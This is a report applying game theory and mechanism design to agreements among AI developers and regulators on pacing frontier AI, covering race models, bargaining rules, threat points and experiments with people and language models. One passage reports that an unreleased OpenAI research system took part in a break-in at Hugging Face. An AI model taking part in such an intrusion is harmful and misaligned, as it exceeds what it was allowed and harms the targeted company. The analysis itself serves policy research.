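# Designing agreements among AI developers and regulators that hold when groups defect and risk information is private

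## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

An agreement among AI developers is a set of actions, payments and reports that they jointly promise, sometimes with a government regulator as a further party. A court may enforce it, or it may depend entirely on the parties' own interest in keeping it. The agreements here concern how fast developers advance AI. A developer races when it develops AI at full speed, and paces when it limits capabilities to what safety work can support. A developer that paces alone loses customers to its rivals, while those rivals also benefit from the lower risk of an accident. All the developers may therefore want everyone to pace, yet none may do it.

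Economists have two bodies of theory for such problems. Cooperative game theory is the study of what groups can secure by acting together and how their members might divide it. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested parties, each knowing things the others don't, to bring about a chosen outcome. A designer of AI agreements needs both, because parties may misstate what they know about risk and because two or more of them may gain by breaking the agreement together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments among the main reasons cooperation fails. They were writing about AI agents that interact with one another, but companies face the same two difficulties.

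### The parties, their promises and their private knowledge

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A regulator is any public body with power over them, whether it licenses models, fines companies or controls exports. Other firms can also take part in agreements, as the chip maker Nvidia did when it signed the White House accord of September 2026 with those five developers. The accord is a voluntary set of promises about internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

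Most promises developers might make concern their own conduct. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to common limits that none will cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. He has not said where the first limit should lie, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Anthropic was introducing an experimental wait of its own.

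Developers can also promise to let outsiders inspect them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, who check whether the company keeps its commitments. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the work with them had begun.

A regulator can hold every company to the same rules at the same time and verify that a slowdown is happening. According to experts consulted for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the laboratories want this from government. A regulator can also give companies legal cover. Amodei's September essay notes that some useful forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult without government support.

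Each party knows things that the others do not. Developers conduct much of their own testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so they see the results first and may be the only ones who do. They also know what their unreleased models can do. An unreleased OpenAI research system took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people outside OpenAI had little way of judging that system beforehand. But according to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to an internal test. A developer's private information is often the best available, but it can still be poor.

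A regulator can compare companies, and it may hold intelligence about foreign labs. In the summer of 2026, US officials concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had to delay the full release. Neither company could have made that comparison from its own test results alone.

### Three developers and one market

A small example shows how the trap works. Three equal developers compete for a market worth 210, in any unit. Each decides once whether to race or to pace, without seeing the others' choices. They divide the market in proportion to their weights, which are 3 for a racer and 1 for a pacer. Each racer also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would leave all three with nothing.

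If *k* developers race, the weights add up to 3*k* + (3 − *k*) = 3 + 2*k*, and the market survives with probability 1 − 0.1*k*. The expected payoffs are then:

- for each racer, (1 − 0.1*k*) × 210 × 3 / (3 + 2*k*)
- for each pacer, (1 − 0.1*k*) × 210 × 1 / (3 + 2*k*)

With one racer, for instance, the weights are 3, 1 and 1. The racer's share is three fifths of 210, or 126, and a 90 percent chance of keeping it has an expected value of 113.4.

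| Developers racing | Chance of disaster | Each racer gets | Each pacer gets | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 70 | 210 |
| 1 | 10% | 113.4 | 37.8 | 189 |
| 2 | 20% | 72 | 24 | 168 |
| 3 | 30% | 49 | – | 147 |

If both rivals pace, a developer gets 113.4 by racing and 70 by pacing. If only one rival races, it gets 72 by racing and 37.8 by pacing, and if both race, it gets 49 by racing and 24 by pacing. The developer gets more by racing whatever its rivals do, and game theorists call such a choice dominant. All three developers therefore race and expect 49 each, although each would have got 70 if all three had paced.

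This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and get longer sentences than if both had kept silent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to AI laboratories. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 company employees, described the same predicament, saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

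A developer that races alone gains 43.4. Its larger market share is worth an extra 56 (126 − 70), and the risk of disaster reduces that by 12.6. The same risk reduces the other two developers' payoffs by 8.4 in total, which the racer has no reason to count. Making the racer bear the full loss of 21 would still leave it a gain of 35 (56 − 21), so its neglect of the others' losses is only part of the problem. Fixing the market shares in advance would stop it from racing, because a developer with a guaranteed third of the market would get 63 by racing alone and 70 by pacing.

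*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the same two forces in a much richer model, in which three laboratories compete for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. In that model, which force matters more depends on how dangerous it is to develop at full speed. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing when full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and for 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent. These figures are averages over the two orders in which the forces can be removed, and Gan presents the inputs as an illustrative scenario. The example's conclusion that the fight over market share matters most may therefore not hold if full speed is less dangerous than in Gan's worst case.

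Racing stays dominant as long as each racer adds less than about 26.7 points to the chance of disaster, so the dilemma does not depend on the exact figure of 10. At 26.7 points, a developer with two racing rivals gets 14 whether or not it races. The other simplifications matter more. The three developers are equal, they know the risk, nobody counts the harm to the public, and each chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. In that model, mutual restraint can hold without an agreement if the risk is high enough.

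### What the parties bargain over

The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement. In the example, each developer gets 49, and none would sign for less. Joint pacing gives each developer 21 more, for a total gain of 63 that an agreement has to divide. Sometimes a party acts to shift the disagreement point in its own favour, for example by buying chips that would be useful mainly in a race. Game theorists then call the disagreement point a threat point.

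Equal developers who split the market equally don't need to compensate one another. But if one of them had a lead and expected 75 from an open race, it would refuse a pacing agreement that gave it 70 unless the other two made up the missing 5. A transfer is anything of value that one party gives another to make a deal acceptable. It can be money, computing power, access to a model or the results of safety research.

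A party's type is what it privately knows, such as the accident risk of its own model. Suppose the three developers all start out believing that each one that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, but one then finds in its own tests that it adds 20. If all three race, the chance of disaster is 40 percent rather than 30, and each developer's expected payoff is 42 rather than 49. The other two are then bargaining from the wrong disagreement point, and only the developer with the test results can correct them.

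A developer may prefer to keep its true risk figure private. If the agreement makes the riskiest developer slow down most, a developer whose figure is 20 has a reason to report 10. If it pays developers to slow down, and pays more when their risk is higher, a developer whose figure is 10 has a reason to report 20. An agreement is incentive compatible when each party does best by reporting its type (here, its risk figure) truthfully.

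### Deviations by one party and by several

A deviation is a departure from the agreement. The most familiar test of whether parties will keep to an agreement is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no single party gains by deviating while the others stick to theirs. In the example, the only Nash equilibrium is for every developer to race. Joint pacing fails the test because any developer can go from 70 to 113.4 by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh apply a stricter test to their two firms, requiring that neither can gain by changing its strategy, whatever has happened so far. This rules out restraint that depends on a bluff, such as a threat to retaliate that a firm would not want to carry out.

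An agreement can make joint pacing a Nash equilibrium by penalizing racing. Suppose the three developers promise to pace, and any two of them can vote to fine a racer 50, payable to the state. If one developer races alone, the other two can fine it, leaving it with 63.4 instead of the 70 it would get if all three paced. No single developer therefore gains by racing.

If two developers race together, their two of the three votes let them block the fine, and each gets 72 instead of the 70 it would get if all three paced. The third developer's payoff falls from 70 to 24. Neither racer has a reason to switch back, since a developer that paced while its partner raced would get only 37.8. So although the agreement is a Nash equilibrium, two of its three members can profit by breaking it together.

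A coalition is any group of parties that can coordinate its actions, and the grand coalition is everyone. An agreement is coalition-robust if no coalition gains by deviating together. Under the agreement with the voting rule, single developers don't gain by deviating, and neither does the grand coalition, whose members would get 49 each if they all raced, but pairs do. A designer therefore has to check coalitions of every size. Counting single parties, *n* parties can form 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 coalitions, which makes seven for three developers and 63 for the six companies that signed the White House accord. Game theorists have several exact versions of this test, including the core, and an agreement can pass one version and fail another.

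A coalition can also include the regulator. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. In this report's terms, the critics fear a coalition of the regulator and established developers that gains at the expense of newcomers.

### The question in late 2026 and the order of the work

By late 2026 this had become a practical problem. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September. The companies that signed the White House accord have since agreed on dates for auditors, internal controls and board reviews, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the accord sets no limit on speed, as Gan notes, so the terms of any agreement on pace are still open.

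A designer can follow the steps below in order, though a change made at a late step will often require returning to an early one. For example, a payment that persuades the leading developer to join may give the two developers that pay it a reason to leave together.

1. Work out what each party can expect without an agreement.
2. Divide the gains, and allow for parties that use threats to enlarge their part.
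3. Get truthful reports about risk from the parties that hold the information.
4. Test the terms against every coalition that might leave together.
5. Repeat that test for coalitions whose members know different things and have to decide what to tell one another.
6. Secure enough members, and reckon with outsiders, meaning developers that have not joined and that the agreement does not bind.
7. Arrange to detect a breach and answer it. Much depends on the monitoring lag, the time between a breach and the moment the other parties can see it, because a cheat can build up a lead in the meantime.
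8. Fit the agreement to competition law, which restricts deals among rivals, and to the commitments that developers have already made.

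## What each party can expect without an agreement

In the three-developer example, the disagreement point of 49 each followed from the numbers given. For real developers, it has to come from estimates of how fast each would go, how likely a disaster would be at those speeds, and how they would divide the prize (the market and any other advantages that go to the leader). It also depends on what the government would do if the developers reached no agreement.

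A developer has less reason to sign an agreement if it expects a law that would make it pace anyway, and more reason if it expects the government to sue companies that race. In the example, suppose all three developers think there is a 40 percent chance of such a law. Each then expects 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 49 = 57.4 without an agreement, so joint pacing adds 12.6 rather than 21. Now suppose they expect lawsuits instead of a law, and the lawsuits reduce the expected payoff of each company that races by 10. Racing is still dominant, so each developer expects 39 without an agreement, and joint pacing adds 31.

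The White House accord is the best evidence of the US government's intentions. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and mentions only that turning its steps into law over time might make sense. Such a law would make the controls and audits compulsory, but each company could still choose its own speed. For now, a designer should probably assume that the US government would not limit speed on its own, and then check how much the answer changes if it would.

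### A model of three racing laboratories

Gan's model quantifies speed, risk and the prize together. It covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research.

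Slowing down has a benefit and a cost. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. But a slower lab also spends longer with dangerous models in use. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. Each lab tries to maximize

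e<sup>−*H*</sup> × e<sup>−*rT*</sup> × (Π*p* + *B*)

Here e<sup>−*H*</sup> is the chance that no catastrophe happens at any of the labs, *T* is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and *r* is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. *B* is what every surviving lab keeps, Π is the prize for the winner, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, which depends partly on who finishes first. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

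To find out how fast the labs go, Gan works out how much a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. If one rule binds all the labs, the answer is 0.0025, which is simply the cost of waiting a month. A lab that decides for itself has a higher hurdle. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and by arriving sooner it also takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. With *N* labs, the hurdle is

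*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. Gan calls the gap between the two hurdles the racing wedge. If a month's delay lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.05, it would be worth twenty times its cost to the labs jointly, and yet no lab would accept it alone.

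| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan's payoff formula converts these results into a disagreement point, the payoff each lab can expect without an agreement. Racing gives each lab 24 percent of what it would expect if it could finish at once and in complete safety. The common rule gives each lab 79 percent. A weaker rule that may add only 12 months gives each lab 49 percent, about twice the payoff from racing.

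More labs make matters worse, because each lab takes into account a smaller part of the hazard it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle rises from 0.050 with two labs to 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. This result depends on Gan's assumption that, at a given research share, the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it has. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

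Open source would remove the wedge completely if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead of the others, so there would be no contest to win. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone equally, so a lab would weigh all the hazard it adds against its own gain. The labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read them too. The model also covers only the danger of losing control over AI, not the harm that people might do with published findings.

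If only one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. According to Gan's formula, the lab that holds back ends up about a fifth worse off than if all three had raced, while each of its rivals ends up about twice as well off.

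The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs race this hard. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on those inputs. If an unrestrained takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84 months.

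The risk at full speed matters more. If that risk is 25 percent rather than 75 percent, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. By Gan's formulas, racing is then worth 72 percent of the ideal to each lab, and the common rule is worth 85 percent. An agreement would more than triple each lab's prospects under the high estimate but improve them by only about 19 percent under the low one. Developers who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about how much they should give up for an agreement.

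Changing some of the other assumptions could eliminate the result. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only add exposure, and neither the racing labs nor the common rule would slow down. When the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the labs do not choose the 50 percent that Gan assumes, however strong the contest. Labs in the model also earn nothing from customers along the way, which makes the research share of 0.06 percent hard to take literally. Still, a common rule is slower and safer than a race in every case Gan reports.

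### How people and language models play a race

Gan models labs that calculate perfectly, while Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed the choices of real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. When one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4.

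The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or the two players split them if they were level. A winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

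From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they did not. The researchers added the 10 percent group later. They also measured each player's taste for gambling separately, and it did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

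They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after an opponent had chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. That result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates go in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

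The payoffs also differed between the groups more than one would expect from the design. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61.2 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27.2 if it is 60 percent, and 6.8 if it is 90 percent. So players in the 10 percent group had nothing to gain from joint restraint. Players in the other groups had a lot to gain from it, but they were also strongly tempted to choose Unsafe. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and even at a maximum risk of 90 percent it raises a player's expected payoff from 59 to 99.4. A small departure from restraint can be worth as much as a large one when the whole prize goes to whoever is slightly ahead.

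Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the maximum risk was high. People's choices changed much less with risk.

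They also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. With three, four and five players respectively, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 percent. Neither shows the steady rise one might expect from Gan's model. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this isn't a clean test.

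Position mattered for one of the two models, GPT-5-nano, which chose Unsafe 33.1 percent of the time when it was last and 19.7 percent when it was in front or level with the leader. When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50.2 percent of the time when it was last and 63.2 percent when it was leading. Pham and colleagues note that a player that has often chosen Unsafe is more likely to be in front, so its position partly reflects its own earlier choices. The same problem affects the human data.

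The models may not have understood what they were doing. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37.0 percent of the time and the expected payoff 16.7 percent of the time.

Neither experiment shows how fast a real company would go. The human players could earn a bonus of at most £5 and answered to no investors, regulators or colleagues. The setback affected only the winner, whereas the disasters at issue between AI developers would affect everyone. Still, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent in the human experiment made almost no difference to behaviour, so a designer should be wary of any estimate that assumes developers adjust finely to risk. If companies copy one another, as the players seem to have done, what happens without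 an agreement may depend on who makes the first unsafe move.

### Which game the developers are in

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how the value of being first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Many later writers have treated the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do. Others think it is closer to a stag hunt. There, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will too, but goes after the hare if they doubt the other. A more pessimistic view is that the race would harm even the developer that wins it.

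Small changes to the example can produce all three. Suppose the developers divide the market as before, but a single racer creates the whole risk and further racers add none. The last four columns show what one developer expects.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Extra loss to each developer in a disaster | All three pace | It races, two pace | All three race | It paces, two race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
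| 20% | 0 | 70 | 100.8 | 56 | 24 |
| 50% | 0 | 70 | 63 | 35 | 15 |
| 50% | 150 | 70 | −12 | −40 | −60 |

At a 20 percent risk this is a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer can raise its payoff from 70 under joint pacing to 100.8 by racing alone. At 50 percent it is a stag hunt. Racing alone then brings 63, so a developer that trusts the others to keep pacing has no reason to race. If the other two race, however, it gets 35 by racing and 15 by pacing. The game changes from one type to the other at a risk of about 44 percent, where racing alone and joint pacing both yield 70. Adding a loss of 150 makes the expected payoff negative even for a developer that races alone, but a developer whose rivals are racing still gains the same 20 by racing too.

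Raising the risk has this effect only because a single racer creates all of it. In the original example, each racer adds to the risk. If each added 30 points, two developers would race and the third would do better to hold back, getting 12 rather than 7. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, because each party wants the others to give way.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the case for a stag hunt in a model from the research organization RAND. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarizes their model. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two developers of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work people can. Joint restraint becomes stable if the risk of losing control of that AI lowers a developer's payoff by more than being first raises it. The 50 percent case in the table meets that condition, because being first still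 adds 56 to a lone racer's payoff but the risk subtracts 63.

Tan replies that this holds only before the race has started. In Tan's own model, two developers are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so. Let *V* be the value of the technology, *q* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each party, *I* the cost of deploying and *S* the follower's share of the value. The payoffs are

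- for the leader, (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in the leader's and the follower's expected payoffs, so it cancels when a developer compares them. If *V* = 80, *q* = 0.5, *D* = 100, *I* = 10 and *S* = 0, the leader expects −20 and the follower −50. If *D* doubles, they expect −70 and −100, and leading is still better by 30. Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". This region widens as the size of the disaster increases.

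A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival has more reason to go first when the potential disaster is larger. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5. That belief adds 10 to the advantage of leading if the harm from a disaster, *D*, is 100, and 20 if *D* is 200. Tan calls this addition the saviour premium and notes that leaders of several AI companies have justified their own speed on such grounds.

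The argument assumes that if one developer holds back, the other will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. It leaves out the case in which both wait. With *V* at 80 and *D* at 100, a developer that was sure its rival would wait would also wait, because 0 is better than −20. Waiting would also improve the odds, since in Tan's model the chance of safe deployment rises with time spent on safety research. The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt in which each developer expects the other to deploy. This may well describe what happens without an agreement, but it is no reason to think that an agreement would fail.

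The game also depends on how the developers share the prize. With the same numbers, the suicide region disappears once the follower is assured of a little over 45 percent of the value. The labs in Gan's model, by contrast, face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them create risk, and if they all kept to the common rule's pace, each would gain by speeding up.

So the dispute depends on facts that developers may honestly disagree about, including how much one reckless developer adds to the danger, how much of the prize goes to whoever is first, and whether rivals can still be persuaded to wait. If these facts make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement must penalize racing or pay developers to pace. If they make it a stag hunt, it may be enough to let each developer see that the others are pacing, as Amodei's embedded evaluators might.

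A stag hunt also has no single disagreement point. In the 50 percent case with no extra loss, the three developers might end up with 35 each, or with 70 each if they trust one another. A developer that can convince the others it will race whatever they do makes the lower figure more likely, and may therefore get better terms from them.

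## Dividing the gains, and how threats shift the division

The three developers in the earlier example were equal, so an equal split of the market was an obvious choice. Suppose instead that developer A is ahead and expects 69 from an open race, while B expects 49 and C expects 29. The total is still 147, and pacing together would still bring 210, so an agreement has a surplus of 63 to divide. If they share it equally, each developer gains 21, which gives A 90, B 70 and C 50.

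An equal split of the market would give each of them 70, so the weakest developer, C, would have to pay the strongest, A, 20 to reach this division. C gains 41 from an equal split and A gains only 1, so without a payment A has very little reason to sign.

### Two rules for dividing a surplus

The usual argument for equal gains goes back to Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. He asked what two rational people should expect from a chance to cooperate when each knows what the other wants. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the feasible outcome that maximizes

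(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)

where *u* is a party's payoff under the agreement and *d* is its disagreement payoff. With three parties there are three terms. When the parties have a fixed sum to divide, the product is largest if they all gain the same amount. Gains of 21 each multiply to 9,261, for example, while gains of 30, 21 and 12 multiply to only 7,560.

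Nash derived this rule from four conditions, which economists call axioms:

- Efficiency: no other feasible outcome would be better for both parties.
- Symmetry: parties in interchangeable positions get the same.
- Independence of scale: measuring one party's payoff in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an outcome from a long list, they would still choose it after someone struck other options off the list.

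His proof first rescales the payoffs so that the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No feasible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a larger product. He then adds options until the set is symmetrical, keeping every total at 2 or less. Efficiency and symmetry require choosing (1, 1) from this larger set, and removing the added options doesn't change that choice.

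The axioms extend to any number of parties, as Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, although economists have no standard model of how more than two parties would reach the result by bargaining. In Rasmusen's model, each party chooses how tough to be, and toughness always adds some risk that the talks break down. Equal parties get equal shares, and a more risk-averse party gets less.

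The weighted Nash solution allows for such differences. It raises each party's gain to a power, or weight, that represents its bargaining strength, and the weights add up to 1. If the parties can freely pay one another, each gets a fraction of the surplus equal to its weight. With weights of a half for A and a quarter each for B and C, the division is 100.5, 64.75 and 44.75.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the axiom economists have criticized most. Suppose two developers get nothing without an agreement. They can have 75 each, or either one can have 100 and the other nothing, or they can mix these outcomes by lottery. The Nash solution is 75 each. Then someone finds another arrangement that gives 100 to developer 1 and 70 to developer 2. With this new option, developer 2 can get at least as much as before at any given payoff for developer 1. Yet the Nash solution moves to the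 new arrangement, and developer 2's payoff drops from 75 to 70.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that avoids this. It gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain over its disagreement payoff, which is the gain it would make if the other party got no more than its own disagreement payoff. In the example, each developer could hope for 100 both before and after the discovery, so their payoffs stay equal and rise from 75 to about 76.9. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, explains that no rule satisfying the first three axioms can both be independent of irrelevant alternatives and ensure that such expansions never hurt developer 2. Only the Nash solution satisfies those axioms and independence, and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies those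 axioms and protects developer 2 in this way.

The two rules give the same division if the parties can pay one another without limit or loss. The most that each party could gain is then the whole surplus of 63, so parties that get equal fractions of their largest possible gain also get equal gains. A, B and C receive 90, 70 and 50 under either rule.

When payments are restricted, the rules can differ. Suppose that two developers get nothing without an agreement, and that the best they can do together is

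*u*<sub>2</sub> = 100 − *u*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/100

Each unit added to developer 1's payoff takes more from developer 2 than the one before. When developer 1 has 20, one more unit lowers developer 2's payoff by about 0.4. When developer 1 has 80, it lowers it by about 1.6. The product *u*<sub>1</sub>(100 − *u*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/100) is largest where 100 = 3*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/100, which gives the Nash solution in the table. Each developer could get at most 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point where the two payoffs are equal.

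| Rule | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| Nash | 57.7 | 66.7 | 124.4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 | 123.6 |
| Either solution, if free payments are possible | 62.5 | 62.5 | 125 |

Developer 1 would therefore argue for Kalai-Smorodinsky and developer 2 for Nash. Developer 2 might even oppose making payments possible, since it would then get 62.5 instead of 66.7.

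### Moving the disagreement point

Both rules start from the disagreement point, so a developer can improve its share by shifting that point before the talks. If the parties can pay each other freely and gain equally from the agreement, each of *n* parties gets its own disagreement payoff plus 1/*n* of the surplus. With three developers, A gains two thirds of a unit for every unit it adds to its own disagreement payoff, and one third for every unit by which it lowers a rival's.

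| Change before the talks | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| A raises its own disagreement payoff by 12 | 98 | 66 | 46 |
| A lowers B's disagreement payoff by 12 | 94 | 62 | 54 |
| Each raises its own by 12 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

A gains 8 by raising its own disagreement payoff by 12, even though it never races and the joint total stays at 210. If A lowers B's disagreement payoff by 12, A and C each gain 4, although C does nothing.

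Suppose it costs 5 to prepare for a race well enough to raise one's own disagreement payoff by 12. Preparing gains each party 8 before that cost, whatever the others do, so all three prepare. They waste 15 between them and end up with 85, 65 and 45. The incentive is even stronger if preparation wins market share from rivals, which is likely. If A's extra 12 came out of what B and C could expect from a race, the surplus would stay at 63 and A would keep all 12.

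In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), Nash made threats part of the theory. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail. Together these threats fix the threat point, and the parties then divide the gains by his earlier rule. If two parties have a total of *V* to divide and can pay each other freely, party 1 gets

(*V* + *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) / 2

Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs matters, so a party should be willing to threaten something that hurts itself if it hurts the other party more.

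For example, suppose two developers would share 140 by pacing and get 49 each in an ordinary race. Either can threaten to sabotage the other, perhaps by buying up chips it needs or financing lawsuits against it. Carrying out the threat would lower the saboteur's payoff by 5 and its victim's by 20. If only developer 1 makes the threat, the threat point is 44 and 29, and the agreement gives developer 1 77.5 and developer 2 62.5. If both make the threat, the threat point is 24 each and they get 70 each, as they would have without threats.

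In Nash's game these threats use up no resources, because the parties agree and never carry them out. Real sabotage or racing needs preparation. If preparing lowers each developer's payoff by 3, both will still do it, and they end up with 67 each instead of 70. Skaperdas (2006) argues more generally in *Bargaining versus Fighting* that spending on arms or litigation changes what the parties can achieve by agreement as well as what happens without one.

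Nash's theory also assumes that a party would carry out its threat. If the talks failed, developer 1 would get 44 by carrying out the sabotage and 49 by dropping it, so developer 2 may not believe the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find this much less of a problem when the parties deal repeatedly and can sign contracts. A stock of chips avoids the problem, because a developer that owns the chips will want to use them if the talks fail. Preparing to race is therefore probably a more effective threat than preparing to sabotage, and a long negotiation that developers expect in advance may speed up the race it is supposed to stop.

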